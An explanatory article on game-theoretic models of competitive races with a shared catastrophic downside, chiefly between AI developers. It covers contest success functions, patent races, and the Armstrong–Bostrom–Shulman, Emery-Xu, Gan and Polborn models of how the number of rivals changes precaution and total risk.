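# How the number of rivals changes precaution and total risk when everyone bears the disaster

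## What is a race with a shared downside, and what can one more rival change?

A race with a shared downside is a competition in which one contestant wins a prize, each can improve its chances by taking less care, and a disaster harms all of them, whoever causes it. Most formal models of such races concern companies developing advanced AI, and the disaster is usually a loss of control over a powerful system. Adding one more contestant leads every contestant to take less care in some models and more care in others. The change in care does not alone determine the total chance of disaster, because the newcomer can also cause one.

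Leaders of AI companies have described their own position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get.

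### Three developers, then a fourth

Suppose three equally capable companies are developing AI, and each plans to test its next system for six months before building on it. A company that tests for only three months gets ahead, and whoever leads at the end will dominate the market. But a badly tested system could do enough harm to ruin all three companies and everyone else. Now a fourth, equally capable company enters. Each company's chance of winning falls from a third to a quarter, but the disaster would be just as bad. The original three might shorten their tests because they have more rivals to beat, or lengthen them because they are less likely to win the prize.

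To settle which, a model has to put values on what the contestants stand to gain and lose. The prize, V, is what the winner gains over a loser that survives. The survival stake, B, is what a contestant keeps if no disaster happens, whether or not it wins: an existing business, say, or the lives of the people who run it. Precaution means anything that lowers the chance of disaster at some cost in speed or strength, such as testing, security or slower development. Corner-cutting is its opposite. If p is a contestant's chance of winning and D is the total risk, meaning the probability that the race ends in disaster, the contestant expects

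(1 − D) × (B + pV).

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies with a payoff of this kind, with a further discount for arriving late. Cutting corners raises both p and D. With a survival stake of 1 and a prize of 3, each of three evenly matched contestants expects 2 if no disaster happens, while each of four expects 1.75. The fourth contestant therefore leaves everyone with a little less to lose, because a disaster would also destroy their chance of winning.

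The next step in these models is to find an equilibrium, a state in which no contestant gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Most of the models assume identical contestants and focus on a symmetric equilibrium, in which all make the same choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. All three companies may prefer that everyone test for six months rather than three, and still each test for three, because any company that tested longer would fall behind.

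### Turning effort into a chance of winning

The value of cutting a corner depends on how much it improves the odds. Models express this with a contest rule, a formula that turns the contestants' efforts into chances of winning. Economists call it a contest success function, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, survey the many forms that they use. Two are especially common. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced one of them into the study of lobbying, where rivals spend money to win a political favour. In a Tullock contest, contestant i, whose effort is xᵢ, wins with probability

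pᵢ = xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ).

The other is the logit rule:

pᵢ = exp(k·xᵢ) / (exp(k·x₁) + exp(k·x₂) + … + exp(k·xₙ)).

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the chance of winning depends on the ratio of efforts under Tullock's rule and on the difference between them under the logit rule. If two contestants make efforts of 120 and 100, the stronger wins 54.5 percent of the time under Tullock's rule with m = 1, and doubling both efforts changes nothing. Under the logit rule with k = 0.02, the stronger wins 60 percent of the time. Doubling both efforts raises that chance to 69 percent because it doubles the gap, while adding 100 to each leaves it at 60 percent.

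The rules differ most for a contestant that makes no effort. Under Tullock's rule, it wins nothing if any rival makes any effort. Two contestants therefore can't both make no effort in equilibrium, because either could take the whole prize with a tiny effort. Under the logit rule, a contestant that makes no effort still has a chance of winning, about 12 percent against a rival with an effort of 100 when k = 0.02. Hirshleifer gives an example with k = 0.04 and a prize of 100 in which both sides make no effort and neither gains by starting. This difference matters in a race with a shared downside because it determines whether a very careful contestant gives up all of its chance at the prize or only some of it.

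The numbers m and k measure decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. When they are near zero, either rule is close to a lottery that ignores effort. When they are very high, the contestant with the most effort almost certainly wins. Gan uses the logit rule with arrival dates in place of efforts, and sets decisiveness so that a company one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

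Under both rules, adding rivals reduces how much extra effort improves a contestant's chance of winning. When n identical contestants make equal efforts, a small increase by one of them raises its chance of winning in proportion to (n − 1)/n², which is 1/4 for two contestants, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four. Here, "dilution" means both this reduction and the fall in each contestant's chance of winning.

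### Precaution, sources of danger and total risk

A fourth company may change how careful the others are. It may also add a source of danger, even if the others don't change their behaviour. The combined effect on total risk depends on whose carelessness can cause the disaster.

Suppose the three companies' systems carry a 1, 5 and 10 percent chance of disaster, and the fourth company's system carries 5 percent.

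Under winner-only risk, only the winner's precaution matters, perhaps because only the winner runs its system at full power. If the companies are equally likely to win, total risk is 5.3 percent with three of them and 5.25 percent with four.

Under weakest-link risk, total risk depends only on the least careful contestant's precaution, as when a hostile group steals whichever system is most poorly guarded. It stays at 10 percent when the number of companies rises from three to four.

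Under added-up risk, every contestant adds its own chance of disaster to the total. If the chances are independent, total risk is 15.4 percent with three companies and 19.6 percent with four.

The entrant is the same company in all three cases, and the others have not changed their behaviour. Its arrival makes the world noticeably more dangerous only under added-up risk, where the other companies would have to become more careful to keep total risk where it was. For example, if three identical companies each carry a 5 percent risk, the total is 14.3 percent. Four identical companies reach the same total only if each cuts its risk to about 3.8 percent.

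Published models differ on this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology and the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's level, so a rival just behind adds nothing to it. This is close to winner-only risk. Gan assumes that a catastrophe at any company destroys what every company has, which is added-up risk, and his calculations show that the results depend heavily on how a modeller counts the sources of risk.

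In Gan's main version, the total danger at a given pace of development doesn't depend on the number of companies, so a newcomer takes over a share of the danger without adding any. Every company puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety, so precaution here means developing more slowly. With two companies, each devotes 11 percent of its computing power to research that makes its systems more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, those figures rise to 50 and 75 percent. With four, research reaches the model's ceiling of 95 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent. Development speeds up partly because of how Gan divides the danger. When more companies share it, each company's haste contributes less to it, so each has less reason to hold back.

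Gan also considers a version where each company adds a fixed danger of its own. Companies may then slow down as rivals join, but total risk rises in every case he calculates, from one company to five. The levels in both versions are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the decisiveness of the contest so that three companies would put half their computing power into research.

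### The contest without a disaster

Contestants respond to the number of rivals in any contest, even one with no risk of disaster, and the simplest Tullock contest shows how. In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013) describe the standard case, in which n identical players each spend money to win a prize of value V. Nobody recovers what they spend, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending (Tullock's rule with m = 1).

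A player who spends x while the others together spend X expects xV/(x + X) − x. Spending more pays until the last unit of money adds exactly one unit to the expected prize, which happens when VX/(x + X)² = 1. In a symmetric equilibrium the others together spend (n − 1)x. Substituting that for X gives

x = V(n − 1)/n² for each player, and nx = V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

For a prize of 100:

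| Players | Spent by each | Spent in total | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

Each player spends less as the number of players grows, because of dilution, but the number of players rises faster than individual spending falls, so total spending rises towards the full value of the prize. If effort in this contest stood for corner-cutting, each contestant would cut fewer corners as more rivals entered, but total corner-cutting would rise. Whether total risk also rose would depend on how the risks combine.

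### An older dispute over the sign

The fall in individual effort is less general than the table suggests. Decades before anyone modelled an AI race, economists studying patent races disagreed about whether more rivals raise or lower each firm's effort. In a patent race, several firms do research and the first to make a discovery takes the reward.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has each firm make a single payment x at the start. The payment buys a rate of discovery h(x), the chance per unit of time that the firm succeeds if nobody has succeeded yet. Write a for the rivals' combined rate, r for the rate at which firms discount the future and V for the value of the prize on the day of discovery. The firm then expects

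V·h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x.

Adding rivals increases a, which reduces what the firm can expect to win but does not change its costs. Loury proved that each firm invests less in equilibrium as the number of firms rises. The discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are looking for it. The Tullock contest shows the same pattern because, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out, the patent race is strategically equivalent to it when firms are patient.

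Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply with the same main title, changed how firms pay. Their firms spend at a rate x for as long as the race lasts and stop when somebody succeeds. Leaving aside any fixed entry fee, a firm now expects

(V·h(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r),

and each firm spends at a higher rate as rivals join. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, quote an explanation that the economist Jennifer Reinganum gave in 1984. In Loury's race an extra firm lowers the expected benefit of investing and leaves the expected cost alone. In Lee and Wilde's it lowers both, since the race will probably end sooner and the bills will stop with it, and the net effect is to make investing more attractive.

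The net effect follows from Lee and Wilde's condition for the best level of spending, which reduces to h′(x)·(V − W) = 1. Here h′(x) is what the last unit of spending adds to the rate of discovery, and W is the value of still being in the race. Winning brings the prize, V, but ends the race, so a firm gains only V − W. Extra rivals lower W, which increases that gain, so spending rises.

In a small example comparing the two, the prize is worth 1, the discount rate is 0.1 a year, and the yearly rate of discovery is the square root of x.

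| Firms | Loury: single payment by each | Loury: average wait in years | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending by each | Lee and Wilde: average wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.123 | 1.43 | 0.129 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 1.03 | 0.167 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.73 | 0.200 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.48 | 0.225 | 0.21 |

Even in Lee and Wilde's version, each firm's expected total spending over the race, discounted to its start, falls from about 0.16 with two firms to 0.05 with ten. Each firm spends faster, but for a much shorter time. The two models therefore differ more on how fast each firm spends than on how much it spends in total. For safety, it then matters whether danger comes from the pace of work or the amount of it.

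The direction of the effect is even harder to predict if the prize depends on the number of firms. In Delbono and Lambertini's model, the firms sell in the same market before and after the discovery, so more rivals also mean lower profits. Adding a firm can then raise or lower each firm's effort. In their simulations, total effort falls steadily with the number of firms when research is unproductive. When research is productive, total effort rises and then falls if the innovation is small, and rises throughout if it is large.

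In a race with a shared downside, a contestant that cuts corners raises its chance of losing everything it would otherwise hold, B + V/n. As rivals join, V/n shrinks but B does not. The benefit of cutting corners also shrinks, through dilution. The effect of more rivals can therefore go either way, depending on the model. In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013, more teams bring more danger, while Polborn finds conditions under which an extra rival makes each contestant more careful.

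As the field grows, one more rival can first strengthen and then weaken the incentive to hurry. This happens under the logit rule with a prize of 3 and a survival stake of 1, if each contestant's own danger stays fixed as others enter. The incentive depends on the ratio of the gain from a small head start to what the contestant stands to lose. In units of k, that ratio is 0.30 with two contestants, 0.33 with three, 0.32 with four and 0.30 with five. It peaks at three, as Gan finds for the same values, so the third contestant gives the others more reason to hurry and the fourth slightly reduces it.

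## Why did the first model of an AI race find that more teams mean more danger?

Much of the ambiguity disappears if only the winner can cause the disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made that assumption in the first formal model of an AI race. In its simplest case, cutting a corner on safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join. With more rivals, each team therefore gains as much from cutting corners but expects less harm from it, so every team becomes less careful.

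### The model

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose precaution s, its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precaution adds 1 point to a team's score. If μ is 4, that 1 point is a quarter of the gap in capability between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by taking no precaution while the strongest takes full precaution.

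A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the terms used earlier, the prize V is e and the survival stake B is 1 − e, so greater enmity raises the prize and lowers the survival stake.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses these same payoffs to model two players who choose between racing and a moratorium. The danger again depends on the winner's precaution, and a loser who survives gets 1 minus the size of the winner's advantage.

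### When no team knows how capable it is

In the first case, teams choose their precaution without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew their own resources and knowledge but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since all the teams are in the same position, in the symmetric equilibrium every team chooses the same level of precaution, s, and wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its precaution by a small amount, ε.

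The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Before the change, the team won whenever its capability exceeded its best rival's. Now it also wins if it falls short by less than ε. Its capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so the chance of falling within that range is ε/μ, whatever the best rival's capability. Adding teams raises the best rival's capability but doesn't change this chance.

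Each extra win replaces a rival's win. The team gains e from this if no disaster follows, which has probability s, so the benefit is εse/μ.

The downside is the extra danger, ε, in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the downside is ε/n.

In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

Total risk is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With e = 1 and μ = 1, it is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten.

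Suppose five teams all start with full precaution. A team that gives up 0.01 of it raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which is worth 0.01. It loses 0.01 from the added danger only if it would have won anyway, one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.002. Each team therefore gains by reducing precaution until s has fallen to 0.2, when a win is worth so little that the benefit of giving up another 0.01 is also 0.002. By then each team expects a payoff of 0.04, compared with 0.2 if all five had kept to full precaution.

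Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, every team takes full precaution when there are eight or fewer, because capability matters so much that reducing precaution isn't worth it. With a ninth team, the risk of disaster rises to 11 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. With e = 1 and μ = 1, a merger that reduces three teams to two cuts the risk from 67 to 50 percent. This calculation leaves out any strength the merged team gains by pooling staff and money, because the team still draws its capability from the same range as before.

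### When everyone knows who is ahead

In the second case, every team knows the capability of all the teams. The leader wins, and its precaution depends on Δ, its lead over the second team.

If the leader takes precaution S, the second team can draw level only by lowering its own precaution to S − Δ. Overtaking would then give it a payoff of about S − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)S. The second team holds back if S − Δ ≤ (1 − e)S, or equivalently S ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore takes precaution Δ/e, or full precaution if its lead Δ is at least e.

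More teams make the race more dangerous in this model because they tend to shrink the top team's lead over the second. A newcomer weaker than the second team doesn't change the lead, but the more teams there are with capabilities between 0 and μ, the closer the top two are likely to be. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. When e = 1 and μ = 1, total risk is 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three, 83 percent for five and 91 percent for ten.

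### When each team knows only its own capability

The third case is less simple. A team with capability x doesn't know how strong its rivals are, but it knows that all of them are weaker with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster and less need to take risks. In equilibrium, precaution rises in proportion to capability:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

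More teams increase the denominator, so a team of a given capability becomes less careful unless it is capable enough to stay at full precaution. But the winner is the most capable team in a larger group, and more capable teams are more careful. Either effect can be larger.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give the following total risks, in percent, when e = 0.5:

| Teams | μ = 1, no information | μ = 1, own capability | μ = 1, all capabilities | μ = 4, no information | μ = 4, own capability | μ = 4, all capabilities |
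|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 56 | 42 | 0 | 4.7 | 12 |
| 3 | 33 | 63 | 53 | 0 | 3.1 | 17 |
| 5 | 60 | 72 | 67 | 0 | 4.0 | 27 |
| 10 | 80 | 83 | 82 | 20 | 34 | 44 |

When teams know only their own capability, five teams are riskier than two at μ = 1 but slightly safer at μ = 4. Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that only weak teams take risks, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

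That is right for any fixed standard of weakness, but the standard rises as teams are added. With two teams, those with a capability below 1.5 cut corners, and with five, those below 3 do. At μ = 4, the chance that the winner has cut corners rises from 14 to 24 percent. Total risk still falls, because when all five teams are below 3, the best of them is usually close to 3, where teams give up little precaution. When the winner has cut corners, the average chance of disaster is one in three with two teams and one in six with five.

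The reversal is also limited. At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two only when μ passes about 3.8, and by then the risk is already down to about 5 percent. Adding still more teams raises the risk again. At μ = 4, the risk is lowest with three or four teams, then climbs to 12.5 percent with seven and 34 percent with ten. Armstrong and colleagues' graph of this case doesn't show the later rise because it compares only two and five teams.

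### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues put more emphasis on another result, that information increases the danger. The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on μ and e. With two teams and e = 0.5, for example, knowing everyone's is safer if μ is below 1.67, and knowing only their own is safer if μ is above that.

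At high μ, the difference comes from the conditions that produce a reckless winner. If teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner must be weak and all its rivals weaker still, which is unlikely. If teams also know one another's capabilities, two strong teams that happen to be close in capability are enough to produce one.

In the abstract of the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made their advice conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". The finding on information has persisted only in part. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) pointed out that in the original model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. They kept the payoffs and the uniform capabilities but let two states compete under the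 logit rule, so the state with the lower score can still win. The original model is the extreme case of this rule in which decisiveness, m, is infinite.

They found that greater decisiveness generally brings more risk, because giving up a little precaution then raises the chance of winning by more. States that don't know anyone's capability, even their own, are still at least as safe as states that know only their own. Making all capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only if the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, this happens when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent.

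When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners drastically. This corner-cutting depends on a tiny lead being worth a lot, so it fades quickly as luck plays a larger part. States that know only their own capability never learn that they are nearly tied or hopelessly behind, and their precaution responds more slowly. Even in very decisive races, public knowledge doesn't always add much risk. For the values in this example, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent whether or not states know each other's capabilities.

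Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it quickly built up its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge of a wide gap might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed publicly that a close rival was ahead in space, and the United States hurried its delayed satellite programme. In both cases, the United States sped up after learning or guessing something about its rival. The cases are weaker evidence about precaution, since a larger arsenal or an earlier launch doesn't measure how much safety a state gave up.

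The effect of a wide gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safer. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

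Another objection to the finding that teams are safer if they don't know their own capability is that this knowledge could lead them to take more precaution. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, argued that a company's spending on safety may change radically over time, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current work could cause a catastrophe. They can come to believe this only if they know how capable their systems are. In the 2013 model, such knowledge can't have this effect, because each team chooses its precaution once and understands the chance of disaster perfectly from the start.

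Sharing information about capabilities also differs from sharing the capabilities themselves. In Gan's model, companies that publish all their findings immediately slow down to the pace they would choose together, because none of them can get ahead and each bears all the danger that its research adds.

### When a loser's carelessness counts too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precaution affects the risk. They made overall safety a weighted average of the two states' precaution, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous. Equal weights halve the precaution each state takes if neither knows any capabilities, e is 1, and both would take less than full precaution when only the winner's counts.

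A winner now bears only part of the danger that its own carelessness creates. A loser is also exposed to the danger from its own carelessness, but at e = 1 it has nothing left to protect. If losers still have much to lose in a disaster, teams can instead become more careful as rivals join, because they are exposed to the danger they added even when they lose.

This version has only two states, so it doesn't show what would happen with a third. To find out whether more teams still bring more danger when luck plays a part, one has to examine the luck more closely.

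### How much depends on the shape of luck

If a team doesn't know its own capability, that capability acts like luck in a lottery. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every capability between 0 and μ was equally likely, and their result for the no-information case depends on that assumption.

Let g be the gain in a team's chance of winning for each unit of precaution it gives up. The reasoning about costs and benefits is the same as before, so seg = 1/n and

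s = 1/(eng).

With uniform capabilities, g is 1/μ however many teams there are. With other distributions, g usually changes as teams join. Precaution falls if n × g rises and increases if n × g falls.

Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, study how the number of players affects effort in contests where each player's performance is effort plus luck and the best performance takes the prize. They find that every prediction about this effect, whether for one player's effort or for the total, reverses under some distribution of luck.

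In the model, g is the average density of luck at the best rival's draw, meaning how likely a player's luck is to fall very close to that rival's. The product n × g is the average hazard rate at the second-highest draw among all n players. The hazard rate at a given level is how likely a player's luck is to be just at that level, given that it is at least that high. When the hazard rate at the second-highest draw is high, the winner's lead is usually small, so a little extra effort often changes the result.

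When the cost of effort rises with its square, n × g is also the players' total effort. Adding teams therefore makes them less careful in the 2013 model exactly when adding players raises total effort in Ryvkin and Drugov's. Total effort rises with the number of players if the hazard rate increases with luck, as it does for the uniform distribution, the normal distribution and the Gumbel distribution, which produces the logit rule. Total effort stays constant if luck follows the exponential distribution and falls if it follows the Pareto distribution, in which a few draws are far larger than the rest.

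If capabilities are exponentially distributed with mean μ, then g is 1/(nμ) and the formula gives s = μ/e, which does not depend on n. Exponential variables are memoryless, so however capable the second-best team is, the best team is on average μ ahead of it. Extra teams raise the capabilities of the top two without bringing them closer together.

The figures below show total risk in percent when e = 1 and no team knows any capabilities. They are not in either paper, but come from putting four distributions into the formula for s, each scaled so that the total risk with two teams is 50 percent.

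| Teams | Uniform | Gumbel | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 63 | 50 | 42 |
| 5 | 80 | 69 | 50 | 28 |
| 10 | 90 | 72 | 50 | 1 |

The uniform distribution runs from 0 to 1, and the exponential has a mean of 0.5. The Gumbel column is equivalent to a logit rule with k = 4. The Pareto distribution has a minimum of 0.8, and its chance of exceeding a given level above that minimum is inversely proportional to the square of the level.

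Two teams carry the same risk in every column, but with ten teams a disaster can be very likely or very unlikely, depending on how capabilities are distributed. Uniform capabilities have a maximum, so the leaders bunch together just below it, and each extra team makes it more likely that a small sacrifice of precaution will decide the race. Under the Gumbel distribution there is no maximum, and the risk levels off at 75 percent as more teams join. With Pareto capabilities, one team out of ten is probably far ahead, so a small sacrifice of precaution rarely changes the winner and teams have little reason to make it. With even heavier tails, there may be no symmetric equilibrium.

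The distribution of capabilities matters in the same way when all capabilities are public, because the leader's precaution depends directly on its lead. If capabilities follow an exponential distribution, the lead has the same distribution for any number of teams. With a mean capability of 0.5 and e = 1, total risk is 57 percent whether there are two teams or ten.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' version draws capabilities from a uniform distribution and luck from a Gumbel distribution. Both distributions have rising hazard rates, and so does the distribution of capability plus luck. If more than two states competed under the same rules without knowing any state's capability, and only the winner's precaution affected the risk of disaster, extra rivals would still make the race more dangerous.

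The spread of luck matters as well as its shape. In all three of the 2013 cases, a higher μ lowers the risk. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, proved more generally that players make less effort as luck becomes more dispersed, meaning that all its percentiles lie further apart. A higher variance alone doesn't guarantee the result.

There is little evidence about which distribution fits AI development. Ryvkin and Drugov note that innovation often consists of a rare breakthrough after many failures, which produces heavy tails in the value of inventions and the money they earn. The exponential or Pareto column may fit better if one team can pull far ahead through a discovery that others can't quickly copy. If all the teams use similar methods and hardware and run into the same limits, their capabilities may be close together, as in the uniform column. Heavy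 tails in the value of inventions don't settle which case applies, because an invention can be very valuable even if the second-place team was only weeks behind.

Experiments have not settled the question either. Ryvkin and Drugov knew of only one, by List and others, that varied the distribution of luck. As the theory predicts, the effect of extra players on each player's effort depended on whether the density of luck was rising, flat or falling. Total effort rose with the number of players in all three versions, and the hazard rate was increasing in all three, so the experiment didn't test the heavy-tailed case, in which more teams would make the 2013 race safer.

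## When does an extra rival make each contestant more careful?

The 2013 result can also reverse for a reason unrelated to the distribution of luck. Suppose any contestant's carelessness can cause the disaster, and each contestant values survival more than the prize. An extra rival then reduces what each can gain by taking risks, but hardly reduces what each stands to lose. Polborn (2025) models this situation in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. A single developer is the safest case, two are the worst, and each further rival makes all of them more careful.

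### A threshold that nobody knows

Polborn begins with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that even Nazi rule would be better than taking that chance. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, and calculations put the actual risk just below that. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely, because the calculation relied on a theory that could have been wrong. An early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had wrongly treated one ingredient of the fuel as almost inert.

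In the model, each of n contestants chooses how powerful to make its technology. This strength, x, is the explosive yield of a bomb, for example, or how much an AI system may do independently. If any contestant's technology reaches an unknown threshold, disaster strikes them all. F(x) is the probability that a technology of strength x reaches that threshold. Whether disaster happens depends only on the strongest technology, because if it is below the threshold, so are the others. This is weakest-link risk, where the weakest link is the least careful contestant, the one with the strongest technology.

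If no disaster happens, the contestants compete for the prize under Tullock's rule, with each contestant's strength counting as its effort. In Polborn's model, the winner then gets π and the losers get 0, while a disaster leaves everyone with −1. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the expression used earlier, (1 − D) × (B + pV), with a survival stake B of 1 and a prize V of π.

Polborn suggests that the same model could describe criminal gangs fighting over a city. Violence helps a gang win, but if any gang becomes too violent, the government may crack down on all of them.

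In every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all contestants have the same strength. The strongest contestant determines the total risk, so a weaker one would catch up to improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. This remains true if some contestants value the prize more than others, though the one who values it most then determines which strengths can be equilibria.

### Why two is the worst number

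Suppose all the contestants have the same strength and one of them considers becoming 1 percent stronger. It would then be the strongest, so total risk would rise by the full amount of the danger it added.

The contestant's chance of winning would rise by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points, where m is decisiveness and n is the number of contestants. If m is 30, the gain is 7.5 points with two contestants, 6.7 with three, 4.8 with five and 2.7 with ten. But the contestant also risks losing everything it expects to have if no disaster happens, which is B + V/n, where B is the survival stake and V is the prize. If B is 1 and V is 0.1, the possible loss is 1.05 with two contestants and 1.01 with ten.

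Going from two contestants to ten therefore cuts the benefit of extra strength by 64 percent but the potential loss by only 4 percent, so each contestant has less reason to take the risk.

Polborn contrasts this with ordinary externalities, such as pollution, where each person bears a smaller part of the damage they cause when more people share it, and so takes less care to avoid it. In his model, a contestant's own death is just as bad for it however many others die. Adding rivals shrinks only the other part of its loss, its expected share of the prize.

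A single developer would win the prize whatever its strength, so it has no reason to go beyond what is certainly safe. A second contestant creates a race, and with it an incentive to take risks. Later contestants weaken that incentive.

Polborn expresses the balance as a condition. The contestants can all stay at strength x in equilibrium only if

m(n − 1)V / (n(V + nB)) ≤ xF′(x)/(1 − F(x)).

The left side measures the benefit of a small increase in strength relative to what the contestant stands to lose. The right side is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the probability of survival falls when strength rises by 1 percent. For example, if strength rises from 100 to 101 and the probability of survival falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, the elasticity is 2.

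If V/B is below 1, each contestant after the second lowers the left side, so the condition allows more restraint. If V/B is exactly 1, the third contestant leaves the left side unchanged and the fourth lowers it.

A contestant with V/B equal to 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between winning it and disaster. Polborn compares this gamble to Russian roulette and expects almost everyone to refuse it, whatever the prize. That is plausible if the disaster is human extinction, but he also suggests that it could be milder, such as AI replacing most traditional jobs so quickly that everyone suffers. Contestants would lose less in that case, so the prize could easily be worth more to them than avoiding the disaster.

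### Small steps and large leaps

In Polborn's numerical example, danger rises linearly with strength, and V/B is 0.1. At that ratio, contestants are cautious, and each would accept at most a 9 percent chance of disaster to be sure of winning the prize otherwise.

When danger rises in a straight line, the survival elasticity is D/(1 − D), where D is the total risk. Setting this equal to the left side of the condition gives the risk in the best (least dangerous) equilibrium. With two contestants and a decisiveness of 30, the left side is 0.71 and the risk is 42 percent. Polborn's formula gives 39 percent for three contestants, 32 percent for five and 21 percent for ten.

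However, the formula only shows whether a contestant would gain from a *small* increase in strength. Suppose ten contestants are at the level that carries a 21 percent total risk, and one of them becomes 15 percent stronger. Its chance of winning rises from 10 to 88 percent, while total risk rises only to 24 percent. Its expected payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.82, so the original position was not an equilibrium.

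Polborn also states a stricter condition, which requires that no increase of any size be worthwhile. The table compares total risk, in percent, under the two conditions. The figures for the stricter condition are new calculations from his example.

| Contestants | m = 3, small increases only | m = 3, all increases | m = 30, small increases only | m = 30, all increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 42 | 42 |
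| 3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 39 | 40 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 32 | 38 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 21 | 34 |

Extra rivals still reduce the risk under the stricter condition, but by much less when the contest is highly decisive. Dilution makes a small increase less useful because it rarely beats a large field, but a large increase can beat the whole field at once. With a hundred contestants and a decisiveness of 30, the risk is 3 percent under the formula for small increases and 25 percent under the stricter condition.

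The number of contestants also matters less than the existence of a race. Two contestants who would each accept a 9 percent risk for a nearly certain prize end up accepting a 42 percent risk for an even chance of winning it. Both would be better off if neither had tried to win. Polborn shows that when decisiveness is high enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be as reckless as possible, however little they value the prize, so adding a rival does not change anyone's precaution.

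In this model, a contestant that holds back gives up only strength. Polborn also considers a version where strength costs money. He expects most of his results to hold there, though a high enough cost would prevent maximum recklessness.

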